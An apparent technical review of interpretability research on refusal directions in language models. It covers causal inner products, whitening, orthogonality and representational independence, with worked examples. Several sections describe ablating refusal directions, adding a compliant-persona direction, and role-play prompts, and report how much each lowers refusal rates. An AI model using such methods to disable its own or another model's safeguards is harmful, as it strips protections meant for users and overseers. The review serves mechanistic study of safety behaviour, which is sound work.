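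A causal inner product supplies such a vector. If $M$ is its matrix, then $M\bar\gamma_W$ has a positive product with $\bar\gamma_W$, because $M$ gives every vector a positive length. Its product with $\bar\gamma_Z$ is $\bar\gamma_W^{\top}M\bar\gamma_Z$, which is zero by definition. When $W$ and enough concepts separable from it form a basis of the space, only one direction meets both requirements, so up to scale

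$$\bar\lambda_W = M\bar\gamma_W$$

Park and colleagues connect a concept's reading vector to its steering vector through the causal inner product, which converts one into the other. The two vectors would be the same under the Euclidean inner product, but in general they differ, as do the writing and reading vectors of Garg and colleagues.

Finding $M$ from its definition would require the directions of thousands of separable concepts. Park and colleagues replaced that task with an assumption about words drawn at random from the vocabulary. Learning that such a word is French should reveal almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. They assume that the readings of separable concepts, $\bar\lambda_W^{\top}\gamma$ and $\bar\lambda_Z^{\top}\gamma$, are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. (In running text they might be correlated, for instance if French texts were more often about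 men.) Substituting $\bar\lambda = M\bar\gamma$ turns this into

$$\bar\gamma_W^{\top}M\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)\,M\bar\gamma_Z = 0$$

Setting $M = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$ reduces this condition to the orthogonality condition itself, which gives the estimate they used:

$$\langle \bar\gamma, \bar\gamma'\rangle_C = \bar\gamma^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\bar\gamma'$$

This amounts to whitening, which rescales the space so that the unembedding vectors vary equally in every direction, and then taking ordinary angles.

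The vectors $u = (1,1)$ and $v = (1,-1)$ show the effect. Suppose the unembedding vectors have a variance of 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation. The inverse covariance is then $\mathrm{diag}(1/4, 1)$, and

$$\langle u, v\rangle_C = \tfrac{1}{4} - 1 = -0.75, \qquad \langle u,u\rangle_C = \langle v,v\rangle_C = 1.25, \qquad \cos_C(u,v) = -0.6$$

The Euclidean cosine is 0. The causal cosine matches the earlier result from halving the first coordinate, because whitening divides that coordinate by its standard deviation, 2.

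The theory allows other estimates too. Park and colleagues show that their two conditions leave as many free choices as the space has dimensions, and they say they have no principle for choosing among them. If the separable concepts in the example lay along the two axes, the Euclidean inner product would also satisfy both conditions, and the theory would allow a cosine between $u$ and $v$ of either 0 or −0.6.

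### Results for 27 concepts

Park and colleagues tested the estimate in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and unembedding vectors with 4,096 dimensions. They collected between 4 and 63 word pairs for each of 27 concepts. Most of the concepts were grammatical, such as noun→plural, and others included male→female, country→capital and four language pairs. To check whether the pairs for a concept shared a direction, they first projected each pair's difference onto the average of the others. For every concept except thing→part, the projections were clearly larger than those of 100,000 random word pairs.

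They then computed the causal inner product between each pair of concept directions, and most were close to zero. The larger values fell mainly within groups of related concepts, such as the ten verb concepts and the four language pairs. Capitalisation overlapped with every language pair except French→Spanish, which may reflect the different capitalisation rules of English and German.

The Euclidean inner product can be a fair substitute for the causal one in one model and misleading in another. In LLaMA-2, it also made most separable pairs nearly orthogonal, which surprised Park and colleagues. There were exceptions, such as the direction for common→uncommon words, which had large overlaps with many separable concepts under the Euclidean inner product and much smaller ones under the causal inner product. In Gemma-2B, the Euclidean inner product did not capture the structure of the concepts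 at all, while the causal one did. Park and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because Gemma uses the same vectors to read tokens in and to predict them.

The steering results support the link between the two kinds of vector. Park and colleagues generated contexts with ChatGPT-4 and kept 15 in which LLaMA-2's most likely next word was "king". They added the steering vector for male→female, computed as $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar\gamma_W$. This raised the odds of "queen" relative to "king" without changing the odds of "King" relative to "king". After "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word. In a context about who usually rules a monarchy, "woman" became the most likely and "queen" the second most likely. The results are clear for these one-word changes, which were made at the final layer.

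### The whitening objection

Near-orthogonality under the causal inner product is not good evidence that concepts are separable if unrelated or meaningless concepts also produce it, as Golechha and colleagues argued they would. According to the summary by Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, whitening can make random vectors nearly orthogonal even without causal separability.

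Whitening can make contrasts between words orthogonal whatever the words mean. Suppose a model has four words with unembedding vectors in three dimensions, not all in one plane. Whitening turns any four such points into the corners of a regular tetrahedron, whose opposite edges are perpendicular, so the contrast between words 1 and 2 becomes orthogonal to the contrast between words 3 and 4. The same holds for any vocabulary with at most one more word than there are dimensions, provided the vectors are affinely independent. LLaMA-2 has about eight times as many tokens as dimensions, so its contrasts need not be exactly orthogonal. But random directions in $d$ dimensions have cosines of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, so in thousands of dimensions they are already nearly orthogonal.

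The critics tested the point using the method of a follow-up study, in which the original group had extended the theory to hierarchies such as mammal and animal. That study found that in Gemma-2B, the vector for a category was orthogonal to the difference between it and the vector for a subcategory. The critics ran the same code on lists of emotion words and found that vectors for joy had the same kind of orthogonal relation to sadness, although the two are opposites. The pattern also appeared for five nonsense categories they invented, each holding around a hundred unrelated objects, and even when they replaced the trained unembedding vectors with random ones. The last result is the most damaging, because nothing learned from language could have produced the pattern in random vectors.

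The original group replied that joy and sadness should be orthogonal under their definition, because some contexts make both words more likely and the two concepts can therefore vary separately. They added that the causal inner product was never meant to give opposites a negative cosine. They also offered better controls for the hierarchies, using randomly shuffled categories. For true hierarchies such as mammal and animal, the cosine between $v_{\text{mammal}} - v_{\text{animal}}$ and $v_{\text{animal}}$ is close to zero, and it moves away from zero when a random vector replaces the animal vector.

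The first reply is sound as a reading of the definition. The critics still doubted what it meant for steering, where a user would expect pushing towards joy to reduce sadness. Lee and colleagues find the comparison with random vectors weak. If $v_{\text{mammal}}$ and $v_{\text{random}}$ are nearly orthogonal, as most pairs are, then

$$(v_{\text{mammal}} - v_{\text{random}})^{\top}v_{\text{random}} \approx -\lVert v_{\text{random}}\rVert^2$$

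With vectors of equal length, this gives a cosine of about −0.71, which comes from subtracting a vector and then comparing the result with that same vector. So the control differs from the true hierarchy for a reason that has little to do with meaning.

Neither reply accounts for the results for nonsense categories and untrained vectors, so a near-zero causal cosine is about as weak as a near-zero Euclidean one as evidence of separate mechanisms. Large cosines are more informative, but shared words can also produce them. In the tetrahedron, edges that share a corner meet at 60°, so two contrasts that share a word have a cosine of magnitude 0.5 whatever the word means. In LLaMA-2, English→French overlapped with French→German and French→Spanish but not with German→Spanish. Concepts that cannot vary independently should overlap in this way, but so would contrasts whose word lists share French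 words.

### Refusal directions and the output layer

The causal inner product describes the final layer, where the model multiplies the context vector by the unembedding vectors. Park and colleagues leave intermediate activations to future work, and Lee and colleagues warn that the theory does not justify claims about earlier layers. Refusal directions mostly act in those earlier layers. One study that Lee and colleagues review, which covered refusal, hallucination, sycophancy and other behaviours in a 28-layer model, found that reading and steering worked best at layer 15.

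*Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for models that take speech as input. Ablating one direction at layer 16 of Qwen2.5-Omni lowered the refusal margin, a measure of how strongly the model favours refusing, by 7.10. Ablating the corresponding direction where audio enters the language model lowered it by 0.013, no more than ablating a random direction did. Refitting the direction with a different set of harmless prompts reduced the effect at layer 16 to 1.79, still far larger than the effect at layer 8. In a middle layer, the activation is not multiplied directly by unembedding vectors, so the theory does not identify which covariance to invert.

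A second difficulty is that refusal has no clear single-word contrast. Arditi and colleagues removed their direction at all layers and token positions and judged whole answers to 100 harmful instructions. A researcher could contrast typical first words of refusals and of compliant answers, but those words carry other meanings too. Nguyen and Leng (2025) point out in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that even "king" and "queen" could represent a pair of playing cards or words beginning with k and q. The first word also doesn't reliably indicate whether the whole answer is a refusal. In Kazei's experiments, most steered answers began like refusals, but only about a third were refusals.

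The type of vector matters as well. The inverse covariance applies to differences between unembedding vectors, which read concepts. A refusal direction is a displacement of the activations, so at the final layer it would correspond to a steering vector. Since $\bar\lambda = M\bar\gamma$, the matching inner product for steering vectors is

$$\bar\lambda^{\top}M^{-1}\bar\lambda' = \bar\lambda^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)\,\bar\lambda'$$

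which uses the covariance itself. If $u$ and $v$ in the example were steering vectors, their inner product would be $4 - 1 = 3$, their squared lengths would be 5, and their cosine would be +0.6 instead of −0.6. Applying the usual formula to two refusal directions without this change could reverse the sign of the answer. Yao and colleagues warn more generally against treating reading vectors and displacements as interchangeable because both are stored as lists of the same length.

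### Extensions beyond word pairs

Nguyen and Leng removed the need for word pairs by taking the difference in activations between contrasting prompts, such as a truthful and an untruthful answer, normalising each difference, and adding them up. They compared normalising by ordinary length with normalising by length under the whitening map, using $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ as above. In LLaMA-2 chat models, the two versions gave very similar directions for truthfulness and utility, especially from the middle layers onward.

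That agreement is limited evidence about angles, because both versions add up the same differences and only weight them differently. If the differences have similar lengths under each map, the sums will agree even when the maps distort the angles between different concepts. Nguyen and Leng also report that most singular values of the matrix behind the whitening map lie in a narrow range. This is better evidence that whitening changes angles little in LLaMA-2, and it fits Park and colleagues' finding that the Euclidean inner product did fairly well there. The result may not extend to other models, as Gemma shows. Nguyen and Leng tested truthfulness, utility, gender, capitalisation and French→Spanish, but not refusal.

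Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, kept the word pairs and extended the method to all 28 pairings of eight European languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Most pairings without a common language were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product. They acknowledge that whitening in high dimensions can produce near-orthogonality, so they interpret only the departures from it, which followed known relationships between languages. Adding the steering vectors shifted the odds of individual words for many concepts but gave only limited control over the text the models generated. They did not test refusal either, but because refusal is a property of generated text, the same limit could affect any attempt to apply the method to it.

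Even an inner product suited to refusal would not settle whether two refusal directions are separate mechanisms. In Park and colleagues' theory, each concept has only one steering direction at the output, which changes that concept without changing any separable concept. If two different directions both increase refusal, at least one also changes something else, such as the topic or tone of the answer. The angle between them may then measure these side effects.

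The example from the last section, in which a model responds to the sum of two orthogonal refusal directions, also works under any inner product. Suppose $r$ and $v$ are orthogonal under $M$ and the model refuses in proportion to $g^{\top}x$, with $g = M(r + v)$. Then

$$g^{\top}r = r^{\top}Mr > 0, \qquad g^{\top}v = v^{\top}Mv > 0$$

Both directions raise refusal, which a single quantity controls. A researcher can compute the cosine between the directions under several reasonable inner products to check whether a near-zero value depends on using the Euclidean one. But each cosine compares the two vectors at one layer, and ablating one direction can change the activation along the other in later layers.

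## How orthogonal directions affect each other in later layers

If two directions are orthogonal, ablating one at a given layer leaves the activation's component along the other unchanged at that layer. Later layers can still change that component, and how much they do depends on their weights and on the prompt.

### From the ablated layer to the next one

Let $v$ and $r$ be orthogonal directions of length one, and let $x' = x - (v^{\top}x)\,v$ be the activation with $v$ ablated. Because $r^{\top}v = 0$, the component along $r$ stays the same:

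$$r^{\top}x' = r^{\top}x$$

Wollschläger and colleagues give this identity as the intuition behind treating orthogonal directions as causally independent.

The next layer adds an output $f(x)$ to the residual stream, where $f$ stands for its attention and feed-forward steps together. In a normal run, the component along $r$ after this layer is $r^{\top}x + r^{\top}f(x)$. After the ablation it is $r^{\top}x + r^{\top}f(x')$. The ablation has therefore changed it by

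$$\Delta_r = r^{\top}f(x') - r^{\top}f(x)$$

For a small change in the activation, the layer's Jacobian $J$ gives a good approximation. This is the matrix whose entry $J_{ij}$ is the rate at which output coordinate $i$ changes with input coordinate $j$. It gives

$$f(x') \approx f(x) - (v^{\top}x)\,Jv, \qquad \Delta_r \approx -(v^{\top}x)\;r^{\top}Jv$$

The change along $r$ is the product of $v^{\top}x$, which measures how strongly the prompt expresses $v$, and $r^{\top}Jv$, the rate at which the layer converts $v$ into $r$. Because $r$ and $v$ are orthogonal, $r^{\top}v$ is zero, but $r^{\top}Jv$ depends on the layer's weights and can take any value.

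If we ablate $r$ instead, the component along $v$ changes by about $-(r^{\top}x)\,v^{\top}Jr$. The Jacobian $J$ is generally not symmetric, so a layer can convert $v$ into $r$ without converting $r$ into $v$.

Attention adds a further route, because the output at one token position depends on the activations at earlier positions. If a researcher ablates $v$ at every position, the change along $r$ at position $i$ is approximately

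$$\Delta_{r,i} \approx -\sum_{j \le i} (v^{\top}x_j)\;r^{\top}J_{ij}\,v$$

where $J_{ij}$ is now the matrix of rates at which the output at position $i$ changes with the activation at position $j$. A direction that the model expresses only at the end of the user's instruction can therefore influence another that it expresses only at the last token of the prompt.

Ablation removes the whole component along $v$, which may be too much for a first-order approximation. The exact change replaces the rate at $x$ with the average rate along the path from the normal activation to the ablated one:

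$$\Delta_r = -(v^{\top}x)\int_0^1 r^{\top}J\big(x - t\,(v^{\top}x)\,v\big)\,v\;dt$$

To follow the change across several layers, write $x^{(k)}$ for the activations in a normal run and $y^{(k)}$ for those in a run with $v$ ablated at every layer from $l$ onwards. Each repeated ablation removes only the component along $v$, so it never directly changes the component along $r$. The gap between the two runs at a later layer $m$ is

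$$r^{\top}y^{(m)} - r^{\top}x^{(m)} = \sum_{k=l}^{m-1} r^{\top}\left[f^{(k)}(y^{(k)}) - f^{(k)}(x^{(k)})\right]$$

All of the interference comes from the layers' outputs, and it can add up over many layers or partly cancel. If the ablation is near the end of the model, few layers remain to contribute to it.

### A toy layer

Consider a three-dimensional example with $v = (1,0,0)$, $r = (0,1,0)$ and the activation $x = (3, 1, 10)$, where the third coordinate stands for everything else in the residual stream. Suppose the layer adds $\max(0, x_1 - 1)$ along $r$, so the component along $v$ has an effect only when it exceeds 1.

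| Run | Activation before the layer | Activation after the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | (3, 1, 10) | (3, 3, 10) |
| $v$ ablated | (0, 1, 10) | (0, 1, 10) |
| $r$ ablated | (3, 0, 10) | (3, 2, 10) |

Ablating $v$ reduces the component along $r$ after the layer from 3 to 1. Ablating $r$ leaves the component along $v$ at 3, whether or not $r$ is ablated again after the layer. So $v$ influences $r$ but $r$ does not influence $v$, even though the two are exactly orthogonal.

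The first-order formula overstates the change. At $x_1 = 3$, the layer's output along $r$ rises by 1 for each unit of $x_1$, so the formula predicts a drop of 3, but the actual drop is 2. The rate is 1 only while $x_1$ falls from 3 to 1, which is two thirds of the path to 0, so the average rate is 2/3 and the exact formula gives $3 \times 2/3 = 2$.

Because of the threshold, the result also depends on the prompt and the kind of intervention. For a prompt with $x_1 = 0.5$, the layer writes nothing along $r$, and ablating $v$ doesn't change that. Adding $3v$ to the same activation raises $x_1$ to 3.5, and the layer then writes 2.5 along $r$. An experimenter who only ablated $v$ on such prompts would miss the large effect that adding it has on $r$.

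Two directions can also affect each other when neither is upstream of the other. Suppose the layer instead adds $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 3)$ along both $v$ and $r$. Without ablation, the activation goes from $(3,1,10)$ to $(4,2,10)$. Ablating $v$ leaves $r$ at 1 instead of 2, and ablating $r$ leaves $v$ at 3 instead of 4, because the added term depends on both $x_1$ and $x_2$.

### Measurements on orthogonal refusal directions

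Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether orthogonal directions are independent, using an optimised refusal direction constrained to be exactly orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction. They ran 128 harmful instructions through the model and measured the cosine between the last token's activation and each direction at every layer. They then repeated the measurement for each direction with the other ablated. If orthogonal directions were independent throughout the model, ablating one would not change the cosine with the other.

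In the later layers both cosines fell, meaning that ablating either the optimised direction or the difference-in-means direction reduced the expression of the other. Wollschläger and colleagues repeated the experiment on two further models with a larger set of harmful instructions from the benchmark SORRY-Bench. Ablating an orthogonal refusal direction again strongly affected the difference-in-means direction.

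The directions still affected each other when the angle between them was held at exactly 90°, which is direct evidence against inferring independence from orthogonality.

The cosine is an imperfect measure of the effect because it divides the component along a direction by the length of the whole activation. Ablating $v$ shortens the activation, which slightly raises its cosine with $r$ (from 0.095 to 0.100 before the toy layer), so shortening cannot explain a drop. A later layer might lengthen the activation in the ablated run for unrelated reasons, which would lower the cosine without lowering the component. But Wollschläger and colleagues also trained a direction to be representationally independent of the difference-in-means direction, and the cosines barely moved with that pair. A general artefact of the measure would probably have appeared there too.

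The mechanism behind the reciprocal drop is less clear. The two directions might feed one shared step, as in the second toy layer. Alternatively, the model might write part of the difference-in-means direction only once it is set to refuse. Any ablation that prevents refusal would then reduce that direction in later layers, even if the ablated direction had produced refusal through a separate mechanism. The layer where the normal and ablated curves separate would help distinguish these cases. If they separated well before the model was set to refuse, it would be hard to attribute the drop to the lost refusal.

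### Harmfulness before refusal

A model plausibly judges that a request is harmful before refusing it, so activation along a harmfulness direction might increase activation along a refusal direction in later layers. Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction from the end of the instruction and a refusal direction from the end of the prompt, and these directions fit this account. Their cosine in Llama 2 was about 0.1, which is low compared with the average cosine of 0.57 between the activations of refused instructions and the refusal direction. For accepted instructions, that average was −0.14. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction at its most effective layer made the model refuse 94% of harmless instructions, and adding the refusal direction at its most effective layer made it refuse all of them.

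Both directions produce refusals, so refusal rates cannot show whether they do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which judging an instruction harmful and being inclined to refuse it lead to different answers. After each instruction, they asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. If a direction makes the model judge a harmless instruction harmful, the answer should change to "Certainly", but if it only makes the model more inclined to refuse, the answer should stay "No".

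In Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless instructions switched answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left them at "No". Subtracting the harmfulness direction from harmful instructions switched answers to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Subtracting the refusal direction from harmless instructions also tended to produce "Certainly", which suggests that the refusal direction affects the wording of an answer more than the judgement behind it.

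These results support a one-way influence from harmfulness to refusal. The harmfulness direction affects both the model's judgement of harm and its refusal, while the refusal direction affects refusal but has little effect on the judgement. But Zhao and colleagues inferred this from the model's answers. They did not ablate one direction and measure how strongly later layers expressed the other.

Replications of the answer-switching result are mixed. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports that adding a harm direction switched 33% of replies in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the harm direction first appeared to switch 23% of replies, but it switched none once the vectors were matched in length and a random direction was used as a control. It also pushed Llama's replies towards judging requests safe. The causal claim therefore has better support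 in Qwen models than in Llama models.

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) removed a learned harm direction while Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B generated their answers. Without this intervention, the models refused 94.5% and 93% of the time, respectively. Removing the direction near the layer where the harm signal rose fastest reduced refusal substantially, but removing it at layer 4 or layer 30 reduced refusal by only 5 to 8 percentage points. Each layer adds to the activation, so at layer 4 there may be little of the harm direction to remove, and later layers can still write it. By layer 30, earlier layers may have already passed on most of its influence. The experiment covered only the first 50 tokens of each answer, so refusal rates might differ for longer answers.

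Directions can influence each other in this way even when their cosine is near zero in the deeper layers. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowing without Acting* that the cosine between a direction for recognising harm and one for refusing went from about −0.9 in early layers to the level of random pairs in deep ones. Adding the recognition direction still made Mistral and Qwen models refuse in most cases where they interpreted an ambiguous prompt in a harmful sense, though it rarely did so in Llama.

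*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* measured the cosine between a refusal direction and a moral judgement direction, which separates approving from disapproving answers. Both directions were taken at the token just before the answer. The cosine was almost the same in two models, at 0.10 in OLMo-3 7B and 0.08 in Llama 3.1 8B. Ablating the refusal direction barely changed the accuracy of moral judgements in OLMo, which stayed between 0.73 and 0.75. In Llama, the same kind of ablation lowered accuracy from 0.75 to 0.60, while ablating random directions left it at about 0.75.

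The study explains the difference by the information that refusal depends on in each model. It swapped parts of the activation between matched pairs of requests that led to opposite moral judgements. Swapping only the part that represents moral content reproduced 85% of the full swap's effect on refusal in Llama, and 79% of its effect on moral judgement. In OLMo it reproduced 24% of the effect on refusal and 66% of the effect on moral judgement. Refusal thus seems to draw on much of the same information as moral judgement in Llama, and mostly on something else in OLMo. The gap between refusal and judgement in OLMo is uncertain, because its confidence interval, based on 42 pairs, included zero. The experiment also compared refusal with moral judgement, not with a second refusal direction. Still, the two cosines alone would have led one to expect the opposite result, if any difference.

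### Persona and refusal

The character a model adopts may also influence whether it refuses. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) studied a compliant persona, meaning a tendency to share information directly and without caveats, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They computed a persona direction as the difference in mean activations between contrasting instructions, and a refusal direction from harmful and harmless prompts. At the layer where they intervened on the persona, the cosine similarity between the two directions was −0.180 in Llama and −0.279 in Qwen.

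Researchers added the persona direction to the activations and measured refusal on 313 harmful prompts. They then tried to restore refusal by either adding the refusal direction or ablating the persona direction at different layers.

| Condition | Llama: refusal rate (%) | Qwen: refusal rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 97.4 | 69.0 |
| Persona added | 1.6 | 31.9 |
| Persona added, refusal added six layers earlier | 2.6 | 23.0 |
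| Persona added, refusal added two layers later | 42.8 | 69.6 |
| Persona added, then ablated two layers earlier | 1.9 | 28.1 |
| Persona added, then ablated at the same layer | 96.8 | 67.1 |
| Persona added, then ablated two layers later | 85.9 | 75.7 |
| Persona added, then ablated four layers later | 49.8 | 38.3 |
| Persona added, random direction ablated two layers later | 1.6 | 32.3 |

When Llama stopped refusing, it often failed to comply as well. Judges scored 42.2% of its answers as harmful, while another 56.2% were neither harmful nor refusals, typically because they were incoherent or off topic. Answers to 50 benign prompts stayed coherent, so the persona direction did not simply damage the model's output in general.

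Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes refusal and that the persona blocks its expression in a late band of layers. Their strongest evidence, in their view, is that ablating the persona direction restores refusal in that band and fails outside it. Two of the four ablation results, however, follow from the design of the experiment. If the researchers add $\alpha v$ to an activation and then ablate $v$ at the same layer, they get

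$$(x + \alpha v) - v v^{\top}(x + \alpha v) = x - (v^{\top}x)\,v$$

Ablation removes the added vector completely, whatever its effect would have been, so the 96.8% in Llama is not evidence of where the persona has its influence. Ablating the persona two layers earlier could not work either, because the researchers had not yet added it.

The same-layer result is equivalent to ablating the model's own persona component in an otherwise normal run. This left refusal almost unchanged, at 96.8% against 97.4% in Llama and 67.1% against 69.0% in Qwen. Refusal had almost no room to rise in Llama, but it had room in Qwen and still did not rise. The model's own persona component at that layer therefore seems to have had little effect on its ordinary refusals. The direction did influence refusal when the researchers added a large amount of it, as in the toy layer with a threshold.

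Two layers after the addition, ablating the persona direction restored most of Llama's refusals, while ablating a random direction restored none. Four layers after the addition, ablating the persona direction restored only about half of Llama's refusals and few of Qwen's. By then, the layers in between had apparently turned much of the persona's influence into other components of the activation, which the ablation did not remove. This is good evidence that the persona direction can affect refusal through later layers. But the location of the band depends on where the researchers added the vector, and adding it earlier might have shifted the band earlier.

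Adding the refusal direction gave weaker evidence. Adding it two layers after the persona partly restored refusal, while adding it earlier did not, which Zhong and Li take as a sign that the persona acts after the model has computed refusal. But in Llama, refusal reached 85.9% when they only ablated the persona and 31.9% when they also added the refusal direction two layers earlier. This suggests that early addition causes a separate problem. They acknowledge this possibility and base their claim on the ablations.

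Zhong and Li's results are also consistent with two explanations of the suppression. The persona might reduce the refusal component in later layers, as in the Jacobian formula with a negative $r^{\top}Jv$, or it might leave that component intact and make later layers respond to it less. Adding more of the refusal direction could counter the suppression in either case. Measuring the refusal component in later layers, with and without the added persona, would distinguish the two explanations, but Zhong and Li report refusal rates, not this measurement.

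A persona that comes from the prompt may be harder to undo. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) studied role-play prompts in several architectures, including Falcon-Mamba, which carries information along the text without attention. Ablating the role-play persona direction alone left the attack success rate at 79.5%. Amplifying the refusal direction alone brought it to 38.0%, and doing both brought it to 17.5%. A role-play prompt can change the activations in many ways from the first layer onwards, so removing one direction may leave much of the prompt's influence in place. The cosine between the persona and refusal directions was also a poor guide to how they relate. It was negative in every non-transformer model and positive in the transformers, whereas Zhong and Li found a negative cosine in two transformers with a different persona direction.

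A vector added along Zhong and Li's persona direction can cancel much of the refusal component if it is long enough, even though the cosine between the persona and refusal directions is small. In Llama, adding a vector of length $s$ along the persona direction lowers the refusal component by $0.18s$, so if $s$ were five times the size of that component, the addition would remove 90% of it. Zhong and Li's inference that the persona cannot suppress refusal by direct cancellation, because the two directions are approximately orthogonal, is therefore not secure. Their description of the directions as approximately orthogonal is also questionable. For random directions, the standard deviation of the cosine is about 0.016 in Llama and 0.017 in Qwen, so the measured values lie roughly 12 and 17 standard deviations from zero.

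A direct test would remove the refusal component from the persona vector before adding it. Li and colleagues did this with steering vectors for other traits, and most of the effect remained. By analogy, cancellation may explain only a small part of the persona's effect, but Zhong and Li did not test this.

Zhong and Li draw a similar inference in an appendix about the assistant axis, a direction that separates a model's default assistant character from other roles. Its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.118 in Llama and −0.060 in Qwen, and they conclude that the two operate "in largely independent subspaces". Their main experiment gives reason to doubt this, because the persona direction had a cosine of only −0.180 with refusal in Llama, yet adding it cut the refusal rate from 97.4% to 1.6%. None of the experiment's eleven conditions intervenes on the assistant axis, so its effect on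 refusal in later layers is unknown.

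## Representational independence as a test

Exactly orthogonal directions can still influence each other in later layers, so Wollschläger and colleagues replaced the angle with a criterion based on that influence, which they call representational independence. It detects interactions that the angle doesn't show. But two directions can meet the criterion even when the model uses only one of them, and the cosine it relies on can change under ablation even when neither direction influences the other.

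### The definition

Let $x^{(l)}$ be the activation at layer $l$ in a normal run, and $y_v^{(l)}$ the activation in a run with $v$ ablated at every layer. In the second run, each layer computes its output $f^{(l)}$ from an activation that already lacks $v$, and the ablation then removes whatever the layer wrote along $v$:

$$y_v^{(l+1)} = (I - \hat{v}\hat{v}^{\top})\left(y_v^{(l)} + f^{(l)}(y_v^{(l)})\right)$$

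Two directions $r$ and $v$ are representationally independent with respect to a set of layers $L$ if, for every layer $l$ in $L$,

$$\cos(x^{(l)}, r) = \cos(y_v^{(l)}, r) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(x^{(l)}, v) = \cos(y_r^{(l)}, v)$$

The first equation means that ablating $v$ does not change the cosine between the activation and $r$. The second is the same condition with $v$ and $r$ swapped. A pair fails if ablating either direction changes the activation's cosine with the other, even at only one layer in the set.

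The first toy layer from the previous section, which wrote along $r$ whenever the component along $v$ exceeded 1, fails the test. Ablating $v$ lowers the post-layer activation's cosine with $r$ from 0.276 to 0.100. The layer never converts $r$ into $v$, but ablating $r$ still raises the cosine with $v$ from 0.276 to 0.287 because it changes the activation's length.

Measuring at every layer captures non-linear and accumulated effects, which the Jacobian formula only approximates. However, the measurement records only the net change across a layer, so it would miss a case where the attention step raised the component along $r$ and the feed-forward network lowered it by the same amount.

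The definition does not mention refusal. A researcher has to show separately that each direction controls it.

### The search for independent directions

Wollschläger and colleagues looked for such directions by adding a penalty to the gradient search that had produced their optimised directions. The penalty is the squared change in each cosine when the other direction is ablated, averaged over layers. Squaring stops a rise at one layer from cancelling a fall at another. They left out the final layers because a penalty so close to the output constrained the model's answers too much.

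In Gemma 2 2B, they found a direction that controlled refusal and had almost no cross-effect with the difference-in-means direction, unlike the pair that was only orthogonal. They then repeated the search, requiring each new direction to be independent of the difference-in-means direction and of every direction already found. Results varied a lot between runs, so they trained several candidates each time and kept the most effective one.

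They found several independent directions in the models they tested. Ablating any of them reduced refusal clearly more than ablating a random vector did, but directions found later had weaker effects. Even the first was fairly weak. Ablating it gave an attack success rate of about 36% in one experiment, compared with 53% to 80% for the difference-in-means direction across seven models. Without intervention, the rate was at most 9%.

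Wollschläger and colleagues offer two explanations for the decline. It may occur because each new direction has to satisfy more constraints than the last, which makes the search harder, or because the models contain only a limited number of directions that contribute independently to refusal. The number of directions found would depend largely on the search procedure in the first case and on the model itself in the second.

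Repeating the whole search from different starting points would help show whether a model has only a few independent directions or the search is failing to find more. Repeated searches should keep finding the same few directions in the first case and different ones in the second. The variation between runs fits a failing search somewhat better, but a difference in strength between runs does not show that the directions themselves differed. The first direction may also mix several routes to refusal, leaving less for the later ones.

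### Directions that pass the test trivially

A random direction paired with a strong refusal direction satisfies both equations almost exactly. The random direction's cosine with the activation starts near zero and usually stays there, and ablating the random direction changes little downstream.

Representational independence is therefore meaningful only for directions that also control refusal. Ablation is better evidence of that control than additive steering, because ablating a direction can change an answer only if the activation has a component along that direction at some layer and token position.

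The penalty has a related weakness, because it measures changes in absolute terms. If one direction's cosine falls from 0.04 to 0.02 and another's falls from 0.50 to 0.45, the first loses half its value and the second only a tenth, but the second's squared change is about six times larger. The search may therefore favour directions whose cosines are already small where the penalty is measured.

A harder problem arises when ablating a direction changes the model's behaviour even though the model doesn't normally use that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) analyses this problem for activation patching, which copies part of an activation from one run into another. A direction can combine a causally disconnected part, which varies with the input but affects nothing later, with a dormant part, which doesn't vary in normal runs but would affect later steps if it did.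 The paper's example has three hidden units, and we can build a similar network in which an input $z$ produces the units $h = (z, 0, z)$ and the output is $y = 2h_2 + h_3$. Here $y$ stands for refusal, and we compare the directions $r = (0,0,1)$ and $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$.

| Run | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | $(z, 0, z)$ | $z$ |
| $r$ ablated | $(z, 0, 0)$ | $0$ |
| $v$ ablated | $(z/2, -z/2, z)$ | $0$ |

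Ablating either direction eliminates refusal, and adding either one increases it. Ablating $v$ leaves the component along $r$ at $z$, and ablating $r$ leaves the component along $v$ at $z/\sqrt{2}$. In a residual stream with many other large components, the cosines would also barely change, so the pair would pass the test. Yet the network computes refusal through the third unit alone. Ablating $v$ works only because it pushes the second unit to $-z/2$, a value it never takes in a normal run.

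Wollschläger and colleagues found that inputs alone can change how strongly an independent direction is expressed, but that finding does not rule this out. The component along $v$ in the example also varies with the input, because it includes the disconnected first unit.

Directions trained to have a large effect may be especially prone to this problem. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared learned directions with patching the whole activation, which involves no training and transfers only what the network computed. They prove that, to first order, the effects of orthogonal parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. Ablating the three-unit network shows such opposing effects. Removing $r$ or $v$ alone lowers the output by $z$, removing the remaining direction $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt{2}$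 raises it by $z$, and removing all three lowers it by $z$.

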